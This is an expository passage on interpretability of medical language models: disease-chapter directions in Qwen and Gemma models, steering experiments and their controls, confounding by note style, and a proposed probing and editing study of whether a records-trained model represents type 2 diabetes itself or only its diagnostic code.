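Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, looked for directions that represent kinds of disease in 11 open Qwen and Gemma models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. Three of the models had extra medical training. The researchers labelled each of 8,617 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries with the ICD-9 chapter of its main diagnosis code. They used 17 chapters, such as circulatory or respiratory diseases, because they doubted that the models' hidden states would separate thousands of individual codes. They ignored secondary codes, which staff sometimes copy from earlier visits or add for billing.

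They built a direction for each chapter from half of the notes and kept the other half for testing:

1. Run the model over a note and average the hidden states of all its tokens at one layer.
2. Use a sparse autoencoder to turn this average into a list of features, *z*.
3. Average each feature over the notes in the chapter, and subtract its average over all other notes.
4. Decode the differences into a direction in the model's hidden states:

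*v* = *D*(mean *z* inside the chapter − mean *z* outside it)

Suppose a feature for chest pain averages 0.9 in circulatory notes and 0.2 elsewhere, a feature for inhalers averages 0.1 and 0.3, and a feature for dates averages 0.5 in both. The circulatory direction is then 0.7 times the chest-pain direction minus 0.2 times the inhaler direction, with no contribution from dates. The direction includes any average difference between the chapters, whether it comes from the diseases or from how departments write their notes.

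The researchers used the AUC to measure how well single features separate each chapter's notes from the rest. At the best layer, the best single features reached 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma models. A linear probe on the whole hidden state, which the researchers treat as the upper limit for any linear readout, reached 0.90 to 0.93 in ten of the 11 models. So a single feature can capture much of the information that a linear probe finds.

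These scores can be compared with an upper limit but not with a simple baseline, such as a program that counts words. Such a program might do as well as the probe, because the notes kept their "Discharge Diagnosis" section, which names the illness. The scores were also nearly as high in the earliest layers as in later ones. Vaidyanathan and colleagues interpret this as a sign of a consistent circuit throughout the network. But near the first layer, as with the colour descriptions, the average hidden state of a note is little more than an average of its token vectors. If the probe can already identify the chapter easily there, the words alone may be enough to identify it.

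### Steering the answer

To test whether the models use these directions, the researchers showed the models a note and a list of the 17 chapters, lettered A to Q, and asked for the letter of the chapter containing the main diagnosis. They added the direction for the correct chapter to the hidden state at the last token and measured how much the probability of the correct letter changed. They chose the layer and strength of this addition using half of the notes and measured its effect on the other half.

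The paper describes four controls. The first rebuilds the directions after shuffling the chapter labels, much like a control task, to check that the procedure doesn't produce useful directions from arbitrary groups of notes. The second adds the direction for a wrong chapter, in case any push towards medical content helps. The third adds random directions of the same length, to measure the effect of disturbing the model at all. The fourth adds the direction that most directly raises the probability of the right answer letter, in case the chapter direction works only by doing the same.

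The table shows the change in the right letter's probability, in percentage points. The last column subtracts the average effect of random directions.

| Model | Layer | Probability before (%) | Change (95% interval) | Change minus random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 23 | 37.6 | 6.85 (6.52 to 7.19) | 4.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 19 | 46.5 | 5.15 (4.75 to 5.55) | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 32 | 42.2 | 6.92 (6.45 to 7.39) | 9.4 |
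| Qwen3.5-27B | 54 | 58.1 | 4.06 (3.64 to 4.47) | 5.7 |
| II-Medical-8B | 24 | 11.1 | 7.80 (6.95 to 8.67) | 6.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B-pt | 8 | 9.9 | 0.58 (0.53 to 0.62) | 4.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 8 | 44.3 | 1.54 (1.15 to 1.94) | 1.1 |
| MedGemma-4B-it | 6 | 48.3 | 0.57 (0.30 to 0.84) | −0.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B-pt | 5 | 32.1 | 0.15 (−0.05 to 0.36) | 3.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 2 | 55.3 | 0.14 (−0.05 to 0.36) | 0.0 |
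| MedGemma-27B-text-it | 11 | 49.6 | 1.93 (1.54 to 2.31) | 2.5 |

The effects are small, ranging from 4 to 8 points in the Qwen family and staying below 2 points in the Gemma family, where two of the intervals include zero. Editing the taxi model's location changed its choices far more. MedGemma-4B, one of the medical models, gained slightly less from the right chapter's direction than from random directions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder may be the cause, because it came from the model that MedGemma was built on. That would not explain the zero effect for Gemma-3-27B-it, which had its own autoencoder.

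The last column can also make an effect look larger than it is. In Gemma-3-4B-pt, the chapter direction raised the right letter's probability by 0.58 points, but the column shows 4.1 because random directions lowered it by 3.5. Most of that figure therefore comes from the drop caused by random directions. Another chapter's direction would be a fairer comparison, since it resembles the hidden states the model normally produces. But the paper gives no figures for the wrong-chapter control on this task, and no steering result for the shuffled labels. It reports that the answer-letter direction did not reproduce the effect and was almost unrelated to the chapter directions, with a similarity of 0.003 in one model.

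If a model uses the respiratory direction to represent respiratory disease, adding that direction to a heart patient's note should make the model more likely to answer "respiratory". The wrong-chapter test could also have checked for this, but the researchers describe measuring only the probability of the letter for heart disease.

The prompt printed in the paper also pairs 11 of the 17 chapter names with the wrong ICD-9 codes. For example, it gives circulatory diseases the range 460–519, which belongs to respiratory diseases, and gives the sense organs the range that includes heart attacks. If the experiment used this prompt, its instructions were contradictory, and some wrong answers may be due to the prompt rather than to how the model read the note.

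In another experiment, three models wrote their own diagnoses for 1,624 notes while the researchers kept adding a direction. The models named the right chapter in 1.1 to 2.3 more cases per hundred when the researchers added the true chapter's direction. In all three models, random directions did worse than the true one, and wrong-chapter directions did worst. This ranking is better evidence that the content of the direction matters, but it doesn't show that the models can diagnose better, because the researchers had to know the right chapter to choose the direction.

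II-Medical-8B's hidden states clearly separated the chapters just before it answered, but its answers did not reflect this. It gave the same letter for about 98 percent of notes and was right 6.2 percent of the time, close to the 5.9 percent expected by chance. Someone who looked only at the answers would have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't tell heart disease from a skin condition.

### Where a chapter can be read and where it matters

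Changing a chapter often has the most effect at layers other than those where it is easiest to read. In Qwen3-8B-Base, moving from the weakest to the strongest injection changed the correct letter's probability by 2.2 points around the layers with the highest AUC, and by 28.3 points at other layers, where the chapter was almost as easy to read.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose that steering works best where a model turns its computation into an answer. This fits the Qwen models, whose best layers are in the second half of the network, but not the Gemma models, whose best layers are between 2 and 11, near the start. The method may explain part of the mismatch, because the researchers read the chapter from an average over the whole note but changed the hidden state only at the last token. A layer can hold information about heart disease at the words "chest pain" before attention has moved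 any of it to the last token, where the model answers.

A researcher who intervenes only at the layer where a probe for diabetes scores highest could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the information.

### The patient's illness or the department's style

The researchers also tested which kinds of text activate the features. For each chapter, they took the ten features with the highest AUC and counted how many activated on each kind of text. The table gives the range across the five Qwen models.

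| Text | Features that fire, out of ten |
| --- | --- |
| Full note from the chapter | 10 (by design) |
| Name of a diagnosis, such as "acute myocardial infarction" | 2.0 to 2.7 |
| Title of the chapter | 1.3 to 2.9 |
| Full note from the adjacent chapter | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| Sentences about geography, sports and food | 0 to 0.016 |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that the features respond to the clinical situation in a note and not just to its vocabulary. That would support the view that models represent patients. But the same result means that most of a chapter's best features do not activate when the model reads the name of a disease in that chapter, so it is odd evidence that the model has learned the term "myocardial infarction".

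The "10 by design" may also be too high. The researchers chose features for their AUC, and a feature can have a high AUC without firing on every note. A feature that fired on all of its chapter's notes and on 5 percent of the others would have an AUC of at least 0.95, higher than any single-feature score in the paper. Unless the features fire much more often on distant chapters than on adjacent ones, they must fail to fire on some of their own chapter's notes. In that case, the real drop from full notes to disease names is smaller than the drop in the table.

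A feature could also fire on full notes because of how a department writes. Cardiologists may use their own templates, stock phrases and discharge instructions, and a feature for that style would fire on heart patients' notes but not on the words "acute myocardial infarction" alone. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023) describes a related problem, in which a classifier learns to recognise where a note came from and uses that to predict its label.

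Models do represent the format of clinical notes. In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on two smaller models reading notes from the same Boston hospital. Some features fired on line breaks, list markers or the placeholders that hide patients' details. When Mu and Chen subtracted these features while training the models to predict death within 30 days of discharge, the AUC rose in five of the eight main comparisons, in one case from 0.832 to 0.858, and fell slightly in the other three. Format features therefore exist and can affect a medical prediction, though this doesn't show that the chapter features are of the same kind.

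In the adjacent-chapter test, features for circulatory disease rarely fire on respiratory notes. Length and general hospital style can't explain this, because respiratory notes are also long and full of medical language. But lung specialists have their own templates, so the test doesn't show whether the features respond to the illness or to the department's way of writing. Notes on heart attacks in patients on surgical wards would separate the two better, as would cardiologists' notes on patients who turned out to have a non-circulatory illness.

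The researchers also applied the directions, without refitting them, to text from a collection of patient questions. They measured how much of the AUC above chance survived:

retention = (AUC on the new text − 0.5) / (AUC on discharge notes − 0.5)

For Qwen3.5-27B, this ratio is 0.315 / 0.368, or 86 percent. For Qwen3-8B-Base it is 45 percent, and the other three Qwen models fall in between. One hospital's templates are unlikely to produce these results, so the directions must carry something besides departmental style. The strength of this evidence depends on the new text, which the paper calls patient-question text in one place and note excerpts in another. If clinicians wrote the excerpts, some of their writing habits may have carried over.

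Vocabulary could still explain most of these results. "Stent", "troponin" and "chest pain" are common in notes on heart patients and probably in questions about hearts, but they don't appear in the label "acute myocardial infarction" and are less common in notes about lungs. A feature that responds to these words as a group would produce this pattern without representing any particular patient's condition. The test with bare disease names rules out only the simplest version of this explanation, that the features detect the name itself. A more direct test would shuffle the words within each note and check whether the features still respond. Another would use notes that mention chest pain and troponin only to say that the patient did not have a heart attack.

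The directions also respond to things other than the patient. When the prompt described the model as a specialist in the right field, the hidden state moved further along the true chapter's direction and accuracy rose by 2.9 to 11.2 points, even though the note was the same. This shift might be a reasonable inference about the patient's condition, since heart specialists mostly see heart patients. But the hidden state would also shift this way if the direction represented only the topic of cardiology.

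Even if the directions do track illness, they track it by chapter, which is much coarser than by term. ICD-9 puts diabetes in the same chapter as gout, obesity and vitamin deficiencies. A model could have a perfect direction for that chapter and still be unable to distinguish diabetes from gout.

### Coded records as plain text

A general model can also read coded records if someone first replaces each code with its description. In *Large language models are powerful electronic health record encoders*, Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2026) turned each record into a plain list with lines such as "Pulse rate: 121" and "Chest x-ray", keeping only the most recent entry for each code. They gave each list to an embedding model, which is a language model adapted to turn a whole text into one vector. They then trained a simple classifier on these vectors for each of 15 prediction tasks at Stanford,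 such as a long hospital stay, a low sodium result or a new diagnosis of lupus.

They compared the eight-billion-parameter embedding model with CLMBR-T-Base, a model trained on the records of 2.57 million Stanford patients. They repeated the test on 25 tasks in UK Biobank. The table gives the average AUC across groups of tasks.

| Input to the classifier | Stanford | UK Biobank |
| --- | --- | --- |
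| Vectors from the general embedding model | 0.769 | 0.751 |
| Vectors from the records-trained model | 0.769 | 0.736 |
| Both sets of vectors | 0.788 | not reported |
| Counts of codes and values | 0.777 | 0.708 |

At Stanford, the general model was significantly better on three tasks and worse on two, with no clear difference on the other ten. It did better in UK Biobank partly because it could process every code, while the records-trained model's vocabulary covered only 16 percent of them. When the researchers limited the general model to the same codes, its AUC fell to 0.743.

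This is an impressive result for a model that was never trained on private patient records, but it is weak evidence that the model knows what the terms mean. A classifier can learn from labelled patients which entries predict lupus, as long as the vector preserves which entries are in the list. At Stanford, a program that uses counts did slightly better than either model. The general model had an advantage when labelled patients were scarce. With eight examples of each outcome, it beat the count-based program on eight of the 15 tasks and lost on none. With 64 examples, it won on one and lost on two. Earlier learning from text seems to have reduced how much the classifier had to learn from patients.

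Gupta, Delaney and Russo (2026), in *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks*, tested the contribution of the words more directly. They trained Mistral-7B, a general language model, on hospital records with each code written as a description, then repeated the training with a new, meaningless token in place of each description. The AUC for predicting death in intensive care fell from 0.887 to 0.772. Most of that fall reflects how poorly Mistral learned the new tokens, since a smaller transformer trained only on codes reached 0.866 on the same task. The descriptions therefore add perhaps 0.02 over a good model without them. For predicting readmission to hospital, replacing the descriptions with tokens lowered Mistral's AUC by only 0.009.

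Descriptions should matter most for codes that a model rarely sees in records. In *EHRAdapt*, Goncalves, Liu and Ray (2026) trained an adapter that lets a frozen language model read events from the records of about four million patients in California. Half of the event types appeared about 20 times or fewer. The vector for each event has two parts, one computed from its description and one learned from the records. Removing the description hurt predictions of the rarest events more than ten times as much as it hurt predictions of the most common ones. Removing the part learned from records slightly improved predictions of the rarest events.

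This is fairly good evidence that the model uses information people have written about a rare term. That information may be limited, because the description mainly places a rare event near common events with related meanings, so the model can treat a rare infection much like a familiar one. In Marconi's terms, this is inferential competence. Goncalves and colleagues came closer to testing whether a model can apply a term to patients by asking it to identify people with rare infections from the two months of records before their diagnosis. The descriptions helped there too, but those records list the tests doctors ordered without the results, so the model may partly be detecting what the doctors already suspected.

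## How to test whether a records-trained model has learned one term

Researchers could combine the tests they have used on board games, taxi routes and city names to find out what a records-trained model has learned about a single code. The illustrative design below uses E11, the ICD-10 code for type 2 diabetes. Published studies come close to several of its steps, but nobody appears to have run all of them on one code.

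### Three things E11 could track

E11 is the name of a disease, which exists whether or not anyone codes it. In a woman's record, it is also a claim that she has the disease. Entering the code is an event too, because somebody typed it on a certain day, perhaps to bill for a visit.

In most records, a patient has both an illness and its code, or neither. But some patients are ill and have no code, while others have the code for billing reasons or by mistake and aren't ill.

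| What a hidden state tracks | Patient is ill, no code | Patient has the code, not ill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This patient's having the disease | High | Low |
| The recording of the code | Low | High |
| The disease in general | No prediction | No prediction |

The last row is blank because what the model has learned about the disease in general doesn't vary from patient to patient. It would show in the model's predictions for anyone it treats as diabetic. The other two rows hold only on average, since two people with identical records get identical hidden states even if only one of them is ill.

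Patients who have type 2 diabetes but no code for it are common, and so are patients with the code who don't have the disease. *Validating Type 2 Diabetes Diagnoses Across the Madrid Hospital Network* compared codes with full health records in the region's public hospitals from 2016 to 2025. When an admission had the code E11, the patient had type 2 diabetes 94.2 percent of the time. Of the admissions of patients with the disease, 79.3 percent had the code, which the study treats as a lower bound. That leaves about 226,000 admissions where the code was missing and roughly 53,000 where it was wrong.

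Accuracy depends on the code and on which diagnoses are counted. *Clinical Validation of Type 1 Diabetes Coding in Hospital Discharge Records* found that only 75.3 percent of admissions coded E10 (type 1 diabetes) at one Madrid hospital were coded correctly. In Ontario, *Demographics, medication use, and admission characteristics of patients hospitalized with diabetes* reports that diabetes codes identified 80.3 percent of patients with diabetes when only the main diagnosis was counted, and 95.9 percent when any listed diagnosis was. If a model's data included only main diagnoses, many more patients with diabetes would therefore lack a diabetes code.

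### A blood test that nobody acted on

To test whether hidden states track the illness, researchers need to know who is ill without relying on the code. The obvious source is HbA1c, the test of average blood sugar, with 6.5 percent (48 mmol/mol) as the usual threshold for diabetes. Labels from a rule like this, with no expert review of each patient, are often called silver-standard labels.

Hospital laboratories are a poor source of these measurements, because doctors choose whom to test. In the Ontario hospitals, staff measured HbA1c during the stay for 12.9 percent of patients, and for 21.3 percent of those with a diabetes code. *Assessing the quality of electronic health record data* looked at patients in a Florida health system who had already been identified as having type 2 diabetes, and found that 98.6 percent of those with an HbA1c of 6.5 percent or more also had the diagnosis on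 file. Because the study started from that group, the figure gives little idea of how many people with diabetes have no code.

Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026), in *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data*, prove that no analysis of a single dataset can solve this problem. If doctors order a test partly because they suspect what it will show, the records don't determine what the untested patients' results would have been. In a small example, they filled in the missing results in two ways, both consistent with the records. Together, the test result and the decision to order it carried 0.247 bits of information about the outcome in one case and 0.556 in the other. Testing every patient removes the problem because no results are missing.

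UK Biobank measured HbA1c in nearly everyone who enrolled. It told neither participants nor their doctors the result, so the result could not influence what doctors later recorded. In *The impact of population-level HbA1c screening on reducing diabetes diagnostic delay*, Young, McGovern and colleagues (2022) used these results to find people with undiagnosed diabetes. Of 166,846 participants with no sign of a diagnosis in their records, 1,703 (1.0 percent) were over the threshold for diabetes. Half of them still had no diagnosis 2.2 years later.

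These are the people the test needs, and Delphi-2M, the model trained on UK Biobank diagnoses, has never received their HbA1c. The probing step would go as follows:

1. Take participants whom the model did not train on and who had no diabetes diagnosis when they enrolled.
2. Cut each record off at the enrolment date.
3. Run the model and save the hidden state at the last token.
4. Train a linear probe on some of these participants to predict HbA1c, and test it on the rest.
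5. Check separately how well the probe picks out those over the threshold.

If the model trained on four fifths of the cohort, only about 340 of the 1,703 would be left for this test, which is enough to detect a large effect but not a small one. The definition of "no diagnosis" also matters. *Polygenic Risk of Prediabetes, Undiagnosed Diabetes, and Incident Type 2 Diabetes* identifies new E11 cases from hospital and death records alone. That is reasonable for its purpose, but in a probing study it would count people already diagnosed by their family doctor as undiagnosed. Young and colleagues avoided this by requiring linked records from family doctors.

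The threshold also needs care because UK Biobank's readings run lower than those from ordinary clinics. Young and colleagues adjusted the readings to account for this. Without the adjustment, the group shrinks from 1,703 to 1,076.

### What a good score has to beat

People with undiagnosed diabetes differ from others in ways that appear in their records. In Young and colleagues' data, 58 percent of them were obese, compared with 23 percent of people without diabetes, and they were also older and more often male. Delphi-2M receives age, sex and weight as input, so a probe could score well by reading these from its hidden state.

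The baseline should be the best score a separate predictor reaches from age, sex, body mass index, the number of codes of each kind, and their source (hospital, family doctor or questionnaire). The predictor should include the source because Delphi-2M is known to have learned which people have hospital data.

The study by Young and colleagues gives an idea of how high this floor could be. One standard risk score, with its usual cut-off, caught 84 percent of undiagnosed diabetes cases. The number of people it would send for testing implies that it also flagged about 41 percent of people without diabetes. That single cut-off corresponds to an AUC of about 0.72, so a probe with an AUC of 0.75 would hardly improve on the risk score.

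The probe should also predict HbA1c better than the model's own forecast of E11 does. Most of the undiagnosed group were diagnosed within a few years, so a state that encodes only a prediction of the E11 code would still correlate with HbA1c. If the probe adds nothing once the model's predicted rate for E11 is known, it has recovered what the model was about to output. Blood sugar and the future code do differ somewhat, since at similar HbA1c levels, obese people in the undiagnosed group were diagnosed at 1.25 times the rate of others.

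No one has published these figures for E11. For predicting death, FlatASCEND's hidden states covered about 37 percent of the gap between the token counts' AUC and a perfect AUC of 1 in the MIMIC-IV intensive care data, (0.914 − 0.864) / (1 − 0.864), and 7 percent for outpatients, (0.800 − 0.785) / (1 − 0.785). The best possible AUC is unknown but must be below 1, since nobody could predict every death from two days of records. If it were 0.95 in intensive care, the hidden states would cover 58 percent of the gap. If it were 0.82 for outpatients, they would cover 43 percent. The outpatient figure may therefore be low because the records contain little more information that predicts death.

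Sampling error adds to the doubt. Sainsbury and colleagues give a 95 percent interval of 0.857 to 0.903 for the hidden states in their other intensive care dataset, eICU. With the floor fixed at 0.827, the hidden states could cover anywhere from 17 to 44 percent of the gap between the floor and 1. The score may also depend on the classifier used to read the hidden states. A more flexible classifier for the outpatients reached 0.868, though on a different split of patients. A fair floor for that classifier would require an equally flexible predictor that uses the tokens.

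Even a high share would not show that the model had learned a term. Many illnesses lead to death, so a model could predict death from general frailty without distinguishing diabetes from heart failure.

### Changing the state

The next step is to test whether the model uses the information the probe detects. Researchers can take the model's internal state for a person whose record lacks the code, move it along the probe's direction, and compare the predicted rates before and after.

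Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, provide a template. They define a model's competence at a task by which properties its answers depend on. Each of their 14 tasks tests one relation between words by asking the model to fill in a missing word, such as the kind of thing a laser is. They trained a probe for each relation, then used each probe to alter the model's last hidden state by a limited amount. A competent model should change its answer when the edit affects the relation the task tests and keep it when the edit affects any of the other 13.

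On a scale where 1 is perfect, BERT scored 0.381 and RoBERTa 0.334. A model that changed its answer after every edit would score 1/14, or about 0.07. Davies and colleagues conclude that both models are partly competent. But if every edit counts equally, a model that never changed its answer would score 13/14, or about 0.93, so a model can score well without responding to the edits. Because the edits were to the last layer, they tested only how the model turns its final state into words.

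For E11, it would be better to edit earlier layers and report two results separately. After an edit towards high blood sugar, the predicted rates of eye, kidney and nerve damage should rise. The predicted rates of codes that accompany E11 only because of billing should not change. To find these billing codes, researchers could look for codes that accompany E11 at one hospital but not at others, then ask clinicians to remove any with a medical link. They should settle the lists of complications and billing codes before the experiment.

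If the edit doubled the rates of the complications but raised those of the billing codes by only 10 percent, that would suggest that the state is about the illness. If both doubled, the edit would have had much the same effect as adding E11 to the record. Adding E11 is also worth testing for comparison, since a real entry should raise the rates of the billing codes too.

Prescriptions offer a less direct test. Doctors don't prescribe metformin for a disease they haven't noticed, so a model that separates illness from recording should first raise the rate of the diabetes code E11. In the histories it generates, metformin should become more likely mostly after that code has appeared. Testing this requires a model that takes prescriptions as input, which Delphi-2M doesn't.

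The experiment also needs many control edits, both in random directions and towards other diseases such as gout. The closest published attempt, the warfarin study by Sainsbury and colleagues, used 10 to 20 random sets of features in each experiment. With so few controls, even a result more extreme than all of them would have a *p*-value of about 0.05 to 0.09. A few hundred controls would make a real effect easier to distinguish from chance. Nobody seems to have published an edit of this kind for diabetes in a records-trained model.

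### The same illness in other codes

US hospitals moved from ICD-9 to ICD-10 in October 2015. Before then, records typically coded uncomplicated type 2 diabetes as 250.00, and later records use E11. If a model trained on both periods has learned the two codes as one term, it should predict the same later illnesses after either code. This applies the compression test from the taxi study, in which a model should allow the same continuations after two routes to the same intersection.

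The researchers would take a history, swap one code for the other, and compare the predicted probabilities of what comes next. Before comparing them, they would have to group future codes by disease, because a history written in ICD-9 should continue in ICD-9. Some differences would still be legitimate, because the old code also covered diabetes of unspecified type and indicates that the visit took place before the change, when doctors had fewer drugs to choose from.

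A model that ignored the code altogether would pass this test, so a second test should replace E11 with E10. The predictions should change, since type 1 diabetes usually starts younger and always requires insulin. This test also checks whether the model distinguishes the two types, which the HbA1c probe can't do because blood sugar is high in both. The errors in E10 coding make the result harder to interpret. If many of the wrongly coded patients in Madrid had type 2, even a model that represented the two diseases well should treat the codes as less distinct than a textbook does.

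Comparing vectors cannot replace comparing continuations. Johnson and colleagues had clinicians rate the relevance of codes to 96 diseases from 1 to 5. The average similarity between the code's vector and the disease's was 0.30 for pairs rated 1, 0.53 for those rated 2, 0.63 for those rated 4 and 0.61 for those rated 5. The vectors could separate unrelated codes from related ones, but not relevant codes from very relevant ones. Some vectors were also close for the wrong reason, such as those for thyroid conditions and salivary gland cancer.

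A model that has learned only surface statistics could still pass both comparisons, because 250.00 and E11 occur among much the same diagnoses and drugs. The comparisons are mainly useful for detecting a model that has learned the code and the era together.

### A hospital with other habits

If the hidden state tracks the illness, the probe and the edits should still work where staff record things differently. Recording habits vary widely. *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records* (Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 118.4 distinct events per year at Columbia and 28.6 at Stanford. In the study by Burkhart and colleagues, the first day of a hospital stay averaged 97 tokens in Boston and 405 in Chicago.

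Jeanselme and colleagues took a model trained at Stanford and fitted new classifiers to its hidden states using Columbia patients. The model did worse than both the same kind of model trained at Columbia and a conventional predictor trained for each task. Burkhart and colleagues moved the classifiers along with the model. An E11 study should move the probe unchanged to test whether the same direction still tracks blood sugar, and refit it to test whether the hidden states contain the information at all. It also has to measure the floor again at each hospital.

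A drop in accuracy at the new hospital would not prove that the model had learned only local habits. Shahin and colleagues give an example, with invented numbers, in which two hospitals use a warning flag based on a model's representation of patients. The flag is wrong for 10 percent of patients at both hospitals. Sepsis affects 30 percent of patients at one hospital and 70 percent at the other. Of the patients with sepsis, 80 percent die, compared with 20 percent of those without it.

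| Per 1,000 patients | First hospital | Second hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged, with sepsis | 270 | 630 |
| Flagged, without sepsis | 70 | 30 |
| Deaths among flagged patients | 67.6% | 77.3% |

The disease behaves identically at both hospitals and the flag is equally accurate, yet the same flag is associated with different death rates. Someone who saw only the flags and the deaths could not tell this from a case in which one hospital gives worse care. Shahin and colleagues also prove that equal rates don't establish that the biology is the same, because real differences can cancel out.

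Two imperfect tests can provably settle the question if every patient gets both, the tests are equally accurate at both hospitals, their errors are independent, and the hospitals have different rates of the disease. HbA1c and fasting glucose are natural candidates for diabetes. But both are closer to their thresholds in mild cases, so they will tend to miss the same patients, and their errors will not be independent. The proof also treats the disease as simply present or absent.

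### What a pass or a failure would mean

These results would matter as little as a successful probe on clinical notes to Baggio and Murphy, to Harnad, and to anyone who holds the historical view. On the historical view, E11 refers to type 2 diabetes because a committee gave it that use and coders have largely kept to it. These experiments don't test whether a network that receives only a token number can inherit that reference. Harnad could add that only the probe, not the model, received the blood test results.

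For Rhee, a model that passed the probe, the edits, the change of codes and the contrast with E10 would have a small referential profile for diabetes. In Marconi's terms, picking out ill people who have no code is the part of the design closest to applying the word. But the researchers' probe picks them out. The model itself applies E11 only if it predicts the code at a higher rate for those people than we would expect from the floor.

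The results matter most on Coelho Mollo and Millière's account. A records-trained model gets no later training from human raters, so the natural presumption is that its states have the function of tracking what staff will record. To overturn that presumption, the state would have to track blood sugar in people without the code, raise the predicted complications but not the predicted paperwork, and do both at another hospital too. How the state developed during training would also matter.

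A failure could be informative too. If the state were low in people with undiagnosed diabetes, high in people with a mistaken code, and useless at a hospital with different billing rules, that would be good evidence that it represents the recording of E11. The state would be about something real, but not about what doctors mean by the code. A failed probe alone would not support that conclusion, because a list of past diagnoses may contain too little information about blood sugar for any model to pass.
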